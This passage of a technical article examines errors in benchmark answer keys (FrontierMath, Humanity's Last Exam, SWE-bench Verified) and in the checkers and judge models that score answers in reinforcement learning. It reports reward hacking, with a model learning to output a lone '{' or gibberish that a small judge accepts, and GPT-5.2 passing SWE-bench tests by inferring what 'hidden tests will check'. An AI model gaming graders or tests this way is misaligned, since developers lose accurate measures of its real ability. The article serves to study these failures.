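Most of these are equivalent answers, but some differ in substance. For example, the English word "you" can mean one person or several, and a translator often has to choose. Duolingo's lists also show that a nearly complete key takes a lot of work, even for the short sentences in a language course.

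### FrontierMath

In a note dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a forum post about why language models cheat on tasks, mentions that about a third of FrontierMath's official solutions contained an error, but a fatal error can also be in a problem's wording.

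The final count was higher, at 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the update of 12 June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was similar at all levels of difficulty, but Epoch removed 7 of the 50 hardest problems and only 5 of the other 300, presumably because faulty research-level problems are harder to repair.

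FrontierMath had already been checked more than most datasets. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Chance in the choice of subsample is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, so a reviewer may well read the official solution, find it convincing and miss the mistake. An error rate from human review is probably best treated as a minimum, at least for problems this hard.

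### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the exam's makers (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, 2026), describes a contest with $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions passed this test, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts.

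The test made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the models can correctly answer 80% of the others. The test removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% before human review. Reviewers would then have had to find those errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

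FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Using human experts and its own software, it found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The key's answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. It is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, but chemists expect it to be a solid. An expert might call the key wrong or the question unclear, and "radon" would be a defensible answer.

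The exam's makers then did their own check. A revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), puts the disagreement rate for a similar set of questions at 18% or 25%, depending on how they counted dissent among the experts. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from the counting rule, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

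*Humanity's Last Exam* has been revised several times. An early version had 3,000 questions, and Scale AI offered a bounty to people who reported major errors before the set was finalized at 2,500. The most thorough outside revision is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts judged every question, answer and explanation, and the team compared the reference answers with eight attempts by each of several models. The team's own experts then made the final decisions, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain.

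These counts don't imply that 73% of the keys were wrong, since some of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The accuracy figures give a better estimate of how many questions had consequential errors. When Zhai and colleagues retested the models on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, a gain of 38 points. Over the whole text-only exam, it rose by 10 points. If all of that gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the exam, and the results for most of the other models imply nearly the same share. The gains may be inflated, since models helped to find the errors and propose the repairs.

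Most of the faulty answers were simply incorrect, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. But Zhai and colleagues have no separate category for a sound question with several correct answers, and they classify a question with more than one interpretation as defective. Their figures are therefore little help in estimating how many alternatives the key had omitted.

One of their corrections shows how debatable these categories can be. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original key gave a rate below 1, because real graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, and I expect some experts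 would call the question unclear.

The makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as having 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, with a language model checking whether each answer matches the reference. The other 1,500 questions may include sound ones, so the smaller size doesn't show that they were faulty.

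### When the key is a set of software tests

For programming tasks, the tests serve as the key. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, a model receives a problem report from an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix the problem. The project's developers had already fixed it and written tests for their fix. The model sees neither the fix nor the tests, and it succeeds only if its change passes all the tests. Tests written for one fix may reject other fixes that work just as well.

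OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking code. The task was to make its diagrams show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The original developer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description never mentions. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type`, the import fails, the tests never run, and the correct solution gets the same score as a wrong one.

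Other tests check for behaviour that the task doesn't mention. One developer fixed three problems with a mathematical function, `nthroot_mod`, in a single change. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, so a model can do everything it was asked and still fail. In an older example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

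In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for faults in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Three of them rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI excluded any task that drew even one serious complaint. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Altogether, OpenAI excluded 68.3% and chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. The one-complaint rule is sensible for picking good tasks but exaggerates the error rate. If each developer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, the rule would exclude 27% of them. OpenAI itself thought the rule probably excluded too many tasks.

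Even so, it missed many faulty tasks. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. In 49 the tests required particular details of the code, in 26 they checked for something the description had left out, and 7 had other faults. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true rate could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept broken code, since a model that exploits such a test appears to succeed.

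OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 met this requirement by recalling, in its written reasoning, that the setting appeared in a later release of the software. It added that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

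### Why key errors matter more as models improve

A better model makes fewer real mistakes, but the faults in the key stay where they are. Let *e* be the share of questions on which a faulty key rejects the model's answer, and let *a* be the model's accuracy on the rest. The share of its apparent mistakes that come from the key is then

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

With *e* at 5%, the key accounts for about 10% of the apparent mistakes of a model that is right half the time. At 90% accuracy the share is 34%, and at 99% it is 84%.

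SWE-bench Verified changed in much the same way. In 2024 GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks and failed 334. If it failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI later found faulty, those tasks made up about a quarter of its failures. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and the same 82 tasks would make up 86% of them. That figure is an upper limit because models do pass some of the faulty tasks, but it shows why a key that was good enough for a weak model may be useless for a strong one.

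Similarly, as the model improves during training, a larger share of its zero rewards will go to correct answers, as long as it keeps giving answers that the key rejects.

### Test sets and training data

FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified are test sets, so their faults distort scores but don't affect a model's rewards unless a developer also trains on those questions with the faulty key. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce a fix or other details from some SWE-bench tasks. The models had evidently seen that material in training, but seeing it is different from being rewarded for passing the faulty tests.

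*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that the faults in FrontierMath are a warning about training data, because FrontierMath is probably better than most of the material that companies train on. If its key had this many errors, others may have more. The paper also claims that a model could earn the reward on a problem with a wrong solution only by hacking or getting around the grader, but a model could also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem. If no attempt matched the key, a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from the problem.

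It's also hard to say whether ordinary training data has more or fewer errors than these tests. Training questions usually get less review, but they are often easier to check, and not all developers choose them because other models get them wrong. The 42% error rate in FrontierMath is a good reason to audit a training set, but the training set's own error rate could be quite different.

Researchers have trained models on some of these incomplete and wrong keys. The MuSiQue questions that Zhang and colleagues examined were training data, and so were the database queries that Zhu and Kang corrected. *Search-R1* took some of its training questions from the collection of Google searches that Min and colleagues had found to be so ambiguous. Finding out whether the models then repeat the errors requires a separate experiment.

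## Checking whether an answer means the same as the reference

Even after an audit has improved the answer key as much as it can, a program still has to decide whether each of the model's answers matches the key. One training run by Xu and colleagues needed about 480,000 such decisions, because it used 5,000 questions, eight answers to each and 12 passes through the data. At that volume, the computation needed for each decision matters, so this section covers the checkers in order of how much they use.

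### Comparing strings

Exact match accepts an answer only if every character matches the reference answer. It takes almost no compute, and it accepts a wrong answer only when the key is wrong. But if the reference is "Switzerland", it rejects "switzerland". A normalised match first converts both answers to a common form, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles such as "the". It accepts "switzerland." but still rejects "the Swiss Confederation".

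Developers can reduce this problem by listing more names in the key. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) collected aliases from Wikipedia and Freebase, a large database of facts. With these aliases, TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, went from one accepted answer per question to an average of 14, and a model's measured accuracy rose from 49.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on questions that people had typed into Google, and by only 0.7 points on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where two thirds of the reference answers had no alias to add.

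Si and colleagues inspected 50 newly accepted test answers from each dataset and found at least 47 correct in each sample. The aliases were less reliable as training data. In a sample of 50 additions to SQuAD's training set, 16 were wrong, and a model trained on the expanded set did slightly worse. For a question about the nickname of Everton football club, the answer key had "the people's club" and the database listed "Everton F.C." as an alias, which refers to the same club but is not a nickname.

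Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers string matching rejects. They collected 12 systems' answers to 301 of the Google questions and judged each answer without knowing whether it came from the key. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. When the researchers first showed it 64 example questions and answers, its exact-match score was 33.9%, well below those of the ten older systems. Its score by human judgement was 75.8%, the highest of any system.

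Much of this gap comes from InstructGPT's habit of answering in long statements, which almost never match a short string. A model in training can learn to answer briefly, so it should lose little from these rejections beyond some early rewards. More than half of the correct answers that string matching rejected were equivalent to a reference answer, but some were different answers that were also correct, and rejecting those would harm the model more. For a question about Beijing's former name, the key had "Peking", and exact match rejected "Jicheng", a much older name for the city. A model that answers "Jicheng" can't get the reward by changing its format and has to learn to give a different answer.

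### Counting shared words

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual formula is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the reference answer + words in the model's answer).

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answer that appears in the reference and the share of the reference that appears in the model's answer. If the key lists several references, the answer is scored against each and the highest score is used.

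*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of misleading F1 scores. One question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computing problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and a model answered "P is not equal to NP". Each answer has six words and they share five, so F1 is 0.83, although the model's answer is about a different pair of classes. In another example, the answer "0.5–1.4 m" gets 0 against the reference answer "50–140 cm", although the two ranges are identical.

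An F1 of 0.6 looks like a statement that the answer is mostly right. Bulian and colleagues found that it isn't, because equivalent and non-equivalent answers occurred in similar proportions whatever the score, as long as it was above zero. The border question, with "Switzerland" in the key, shows how the string checkers compare with a hypothetical checker that recognises every equivalent answer:

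| Model's answer | Exact match | Normalised match | Word overlap (F1) | Perfect equivalence checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| switzerland. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the Swiss Confederation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not Switzerland | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A definition of equivalence

To build a better checker than F1, Bulian and colleagues first defined when a second answer can replace a first. Given the question and its context, the second answer must contain at least the relevant information in the first, and it must not add anything misleading or too much superfluous detail.

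Sometimes one answer can replace another, but not the other way around. For a question about why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference answer is just "location". A model's answer, "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", can replace it because it contains the same information and more. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" could not replace it, because the explanation would be missing. F1 gives the same score in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that adds information from one that leaves it out.

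Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" means the same as "secondary school teachers" in answer to "Which teachers are retiring?" but not in answer to "Who is on strike?"

The second condition is open to interpretation. A model answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" when asked which acquired condition weakens the human immune system, and the raters accepted this although the reference answer was only "HIV/AIDS". By the same reasoning, "Switzerland or Belgium" might count as equivalent to "Switzerland", since it keeps the stored answer and adds something true, though "Belgium" alone would not. If a developer accepts such answers in training, the model will probably start listing several candidates, which is why the mark scheme for the border question gave no credit for lists of guesses.

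### Symbolic comparison

For mathematics, a checker can parse both answers as formulas and use algebra software to test whether they are equal. It then accepts (3m − 2)/2 when the key has 3m/2 − 1. These checkers usually also use many handwritten rules to clean up the text.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers, two of which could interpret mathematical notation. They took questions from four training datasets and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels nearly always agreed with those of human judges. Almost every answer the checkers accepted did match (precision above 99%), but they rejected about one matching answer in seven (average recall of 86%). Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset and to below 60% on general science questions. A rule written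 for numbers won't match "180 minutes" to "3 hours" unless it also handles units.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they can solve problems with long, complicated answers, which the rules handle badly. A checker that worked well for one model may therefore reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without human judges or judge models by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is therefore an error. Four configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites, even though Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle. The two lowest figures came from the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Researchers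 seldom report which setting they used when they publish results.

In Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Even a full stop after a correct formula could cause one. The configuration that accepted 87.3% of correct rewrites never rejected any, but it crashed or gave no verdict on the other 12.7%. A training program would probably record a 0 for both kinds of failure, although a developer would fix them differently.

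That configuration also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. In Xin's test, it therefore accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the key was smaller. The error rate averaged over all sizes was 16%, which does not show this threshold. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and such a checker would reward them whenever the correct answer was at least 10,000.

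Models don't produce all of Xin's kinds of rewrites equally often, so the percentages are better for comparing checkers than for estimating how many training rewards are wrong. But the test takes few resources, and a developer can run it on any checker before training starts.

### Trained classifiers

Outside mathematics, algebra usually can't be used to check whether two answers are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues gathered more than 23,000 human judgements of whether one answer could replace another and trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict them. The resulting classifier, BEM, agreed with the human judgement on 89.7% of test pairs. F1 agreed on 76.0% when a score of 0.5 or more counted as a match, and on 82.9% with the best cut-off. BEM can correctly classify "He never graduated from the university" as equivalent to "no". Its accuracy was slightly higher when its input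 included the question as well as the two answers, and fell to 84.6% when the researchers forced it to treat the two answers symmetrically.

The classifier BEM was trained only on answers copied from Wikipedia passages, so its training data contained few invented details. In a small experiment, it generally accepted answers that added more specific details, such as a middle name or an exact date, whether or not anything supported them.

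### Language models that see the reference answer

The option that takes the most compute is to show a general language model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and ask it to judge the new answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with InstructGPT, which accepted 30 of 47 wrong answers of its own that contained unsupported claims. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of them. Later models are much better at this, and Huang and colleagues were able to use GPT-4o in place of human judges.

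A large judge is often too slow and costly for training, so researchers have combined cheap rules with a small model. Huang and colleagues checked each answer with rules first and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when the rules rejected it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with this combination and once with the rules alone. The average score on six mathematics tests was 57.3% with the combination and 55.0% with the rules alone, but training with the combination took about a quarter longer.

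They then tried to improve the small judge by training it on examples of correct verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, which the judge often accepted. The model's best score before the collapse was 55.6%, barely better than with the rules.

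Huang and colleagues then tested many judges with 13 kinds of nonsense answers. The specially trained judge accepted 29.5% of answers that were just an empty symbol. The original small judge accepted 23.6%, although no model had exploited this weakness in training, perhaps because the model being trained was too weak to discover it. xVerify, a classifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, accepted 0.2%. In a further training run with xVerify supplying the reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

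The specially trained judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but worked less well as a reward. An accuracy test uses answers that models have already given, while reinforcement learning pushes the model toward new ones that the judge gets wrong.

### TinyV

Xu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to recover correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models reviewed these answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. Correct answers were most often rejected because the model's answer or the key used ordinary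 language, such as "odd" where the key had "Any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation were the next most common causes.

The rejections continued during reinforcement learning, where on average about 20% of the model's answers were correct but rejected by the checker. GRPO provides no training signal from a question when the checker rejects every answer to it. Early in training, this happened for half of the questions in a batch, whereas the reviewing models found no correct answer for 35%.

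TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained to catch these cases. They built 638,000 examples, some from real rejections and some from variations generated by another model, and trained on 159,000 of them, half correct and half incorrect. As in Huang and colleagues' combination, TinyV checks an answer only after the rules have rejected it, and outputs "True" or "False" without explanation. A version that reasoned first gave similar results but lengthened the training run from about 19 hours to 54. The version without reasoning added 6% to the time per step.

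With TinyV, the average score on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from one test, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check. The average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 and 1.6 points for the two models. Those tests may understate the benefit, since Prime Verifier marked them and would have rejected some correct answers there too. However, the researchers had selected training questions that produced false negatives, which favoured TinyV, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

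Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. A developer would want that figure first, given Huang and colleagues' experience with a judge of the same size.

### Why "Belgium" still scores 0

None of these improvements raises the score for "Belgium". It still gets 0 in the last column of the border question's table because the fault is in the key, not the checker.

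The tests of checkers can't reveal that a correct answer is missing from the key. Xin's rewrites all come from the stored answer. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer agreed with the target. Bulian and colleagues state that they reward only answers equivalent to one in the key. A checker could score perfectly on all three tests and still always reject a correct answer that the key omits, such as "Belgium".

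A better checker can even penalize "Belgium" more. In the group of five answers from the first section, exact match rewarded only "Switzerland", so the average reward was 0.2, the standard deviation was 0.4, and the advantage of "Belgium" was −0.5. A perfect equivalence checker also rewards "the Swiss Confederation", which raises the average to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.49. The advantage of "Belgium" then falls to −0.82. Training makes both names for Switzerland more likely and moves the model away from "Belgium" faster.

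### When the judge knows better than the key

A language model acting as judge knows that Belgium borders France and Germany. It could ignore its instructions and accept "Belgium" when the key omits it, or reject "Austria" when the key wrongly lists it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this. They replaced the reference answers in four question sets with false ones and gave 13 judge models two answers to each question, one that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. The judges were supposed to go by the reference provided, so they should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

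Many didn't. These are results for school science questions with a randomly chosen false reference of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common failure was to reject an answer that plainly matched the false reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so Llama, which scored 36.2%, must also have accepted at least 28% of the true answers, although the reference contradicted them. The judges followed the reference more often when it was false but plausible, and less often when it named someone famous.

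To check that accuracy had dropped because the reference conflicted with the judges' own answers, Lee and colleagues picked questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference. The drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted their own answers. More detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step helped little.

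Lee and colleagues call this a failure, and it is one if the key is right and the judge is mistaken or out of date. But if the key is wrong, the same behaviour keeps the model being trained from learning a falsehood. GPT-5 almost always follows a false reference, so it would probably reward "Austria" if that were in the key. A developer who replaces an older judge with one that follows the reference more closely may lose this protection without noticing.

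The experiment doesn't cover cases where the reference answer and the new answer are both true. There is little evidence on such cases, and it shows judges erring in both directions. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was based on one reading of it, such as who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which answers a more obvious reading, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted the reply. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the opposite tendency on Korean legal questions, where the judge treated short official answers as absolute and often penalised responses that gave more specific detail. The judge's false negative rate was 10.8%.

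The wording of the request probably matters as well. Kamalloo and colleagues showed the judge the reference answer but asked "Is candidate correct?", which invites the judge to use its own knowledge, whereas asking whether two answers match does not. When Xu and colleagues had two models look for correct answers among the rejected ones, the models also found three questions whose reference answer was wrong.

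Giving the judge more freedom replaces the key's errors with the judge's. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves and use that answer as their reference. This improved their judging when their own answer was right, but made it worse when that answer was wrong, and they then penalised answers that might have been correct. A model trained on such rewards would learn to match the judge's beliefs, and might also learn to guess what the key's author expected.

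### Measuring both error rates

To find out how often a checker is wrong, a developer can draw a random sample of the model's answers and have people judge each one. The people should first decide whether the answer is true, without seeing the key, and only then whether it means the same as the reference answer. With invented counts for 1,000 answers, the result might be:

| Human judgement | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
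|---|---|---|---|
| True, equivalent to the reference | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| True, but an alternative | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| False | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 458 | 542 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of true answers that the checker rejects, which is (50 + 100)/600, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of false answers that it accepts, which is 8/400, or 2%. If the developer counted only equivalent answers as correct, the false negative rate would be 50/500, or 10%, and rejecting the 100 alternatives would not count as an error. A perfect equivalence checker would reduce that 10% to zero, but it would still reject 100 of the 600 true answers.

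The denominator matters when comparing published figures. Xu and colleagues' 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false negative rate. The equivalent share in this table is 150/542, or 28%. Xu and colleagues' model produced about a million answers. If the checker had correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, it would have rejected about 10% of the correct answers (87,000 out of 861,000). The true rate may be higher, because some of those 774,000 were presumably wrong or in the wrong format.

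Rules tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and language models by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

Both rates are averages over the answers the model gives, so they can change during training while the checker stays the same. For example, suppose that one false answer in 10,000 is a lone "{" at the start of training. With the judge that accepted 29.5% of empty symbols, these answers add 0.003 percentage points to the false positive rate, too little for an ordinary sample to reveal. But on a question that the model solves one time in 20, "{" earns the reward about six times as often as a real attempt to solve it. Training will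 favour "{" as soon as the model produces it. Once all the false answers are lone symbols, the false positive rate is 29.5%.

False negatives can become more common during training if the model starts to solve problems with complicated answers, or less common if it stops giving the correct answers that the key omits. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

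The training log can't replace these measurements. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the observations available during training are, in general, not enough to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. Someone has to supply separate information about which of the model's current answers are correct. In the paper's experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced the accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

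## Working out what an incomplete key rewards

With a checker that makes no mistakes, an answer earns 1 if it matches an entry in the key and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward, meaning its average over many questions of the same kind, is therefore the probability that the key contains it:

expected reward of answer *a* = 1 × P(key contains *a*) + 0 × P(key omits *a*) = P(key contains *a*).

A policy's expected reward is the average of its answers' expected rewards, weighted by how often it gives each answer. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no policy has a higher expected reward than one that always gives the answer most likely to be in the key. True answers earn more than false ones on average only because a decent key is more likely to include them.

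When the model trains on the same question repeatedly, the key stays fixed and each probability is 0 or 1. Values in between matter when the model has to answer a new question using what it learned from earlier ones. The single-question case is simpler, so it comes first.

### Eight attempts at the border question

Suppose the model answers the border question eight times, with three attempts at "Switzerland", two at "Belgium", two at "Luxembourg" and one at "Austria". If the key lists only Switzerland, the average reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Switzerland's advantage is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and everything else gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. If the key lists all three countries, the average is 0.875, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the advantages look quite different:

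| Answer | Attempts | Advantage, Switzerland only in key | Advantage, all three in key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3 | +1.29 | +0.38 |
| Belgium | 2 | −0.77 | +0.38 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | −0.77 | +0.38 |
| Austria | 1 | −0.77 | −2.65 |

The narrow key again penalizes "Belgium", which is correct, as much as "Austria", the only wrong answer. It also penalizes "Austria" only lightly, because four correct answers score zero too and its score doesn't stand out. Completing the key makes the penalty on "Austria" more than three times as strong.

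If none of the eight attempts is "Switzerland", every reward equals the average and the update changes nothing. A model that answers "Switzerland" with probability *p* produces such a group with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 2% at the starting rate of 3/8, 66% if *p* is 5%, and 92% if *p* is 1%. A model that strongly favors "Belgium" can therefore continue to do so for a long time. But when exactly one of the eight attempts is "Switzerland", that attempt's advantage is +2.65.

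A model never produces an answer to which it gives zero probability, so training can't reward that answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of GRPO with faulty graders, concludes that this kind of training can reweight what a model already does but can't reliably add anything new. For the same reason, a model that never says "Austria" won't learn to say it from a wrong key.

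### Repeating the update

The next table shows the results of applying the average GRPO update up to ten times, with a step size of 1 and exact probabilities instead of random samples. The updates include no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

| | Switzerland | Belgium | Luxembourg | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Narrow key, 5 updates | 91.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
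| Narrow key, 10 updates | 97.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Full key, 5 updates | 46.8% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.6% |
| Full key, 10 updates | 51.6% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 1.1% |

Austria nearly disappears with either key. With the narrow key, the model loses two true answers, but it doesn't give false ones more often. The one small exception is that Austria's share of the answers other than Switzerland rises from 20% to 28%, because the model gives Belgium and Luxembourg more often than Austria, so training pushes them down more often. Rad and colleagues' equations have the same effect, with the rejected answers drifting toward equal shares of the remaining probability.

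The full key doesn't keep the three countries level either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how fast one answer pulls away from another. If *p* is an answer's probability and *a* is its reward minus the policy's average reward, then

rate of change of log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂.

With the full key, Switzerland and Belgium both have *a* = 0.125, but Switzerland starts out more common, so the rate is 0.375 × 0.125 − 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.016. With the narrow key, the rate is 0.375 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.328, 21 times as fast. Completing the key therefore slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. Rad and colleagues likewise predict that the accepted answer with the highest starting probability eventually gets all the probability.

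A penalty for drifting from the starting model changes what training maximises, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable even with such a penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a penalty of strength β, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so the penalty protects alternatives very well if the key lists them. With the full key, Switzerland and Belgium stay at 3 to 2 however long training lasts. The penalty protects unlisted alternatives poorly. With the narrow key, the ratio grows by a factor of exp(1/β), and Switzerland ends up with 82% of the probability if β is 0.5 and more than 99.9% if β is 0.1.

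### Random errors and the factor J

Rad and colleagues summarise a grader's errors in one number, Youden's J:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

To see where it comes from, assume that errors are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection (FNR) and every incorrect answer the same chance of acceptance (FPR). A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR. The gap between them is J, where a perfect grader would have a gap of 1. If a share *c* of the attempts is correct, the group's average reward is FPR + J*c*, and subtracting it gives

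correct answers: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J*c*) = J(1 − *c*)

incorrect answers: FPR − (FPR + J*c*) = −J*c*.

A perfect grader would give correct answers 1 − *c* and incorrect answers −*c*, so random errors multiply both by J. As Gupta and Joshi note, this is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. With a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, J is 0.7. But in a group where seven of eight answers are correct, the gap between correct and incorrect answers after the division is 1.55, about half the 3.02 that a perfect grader would give.

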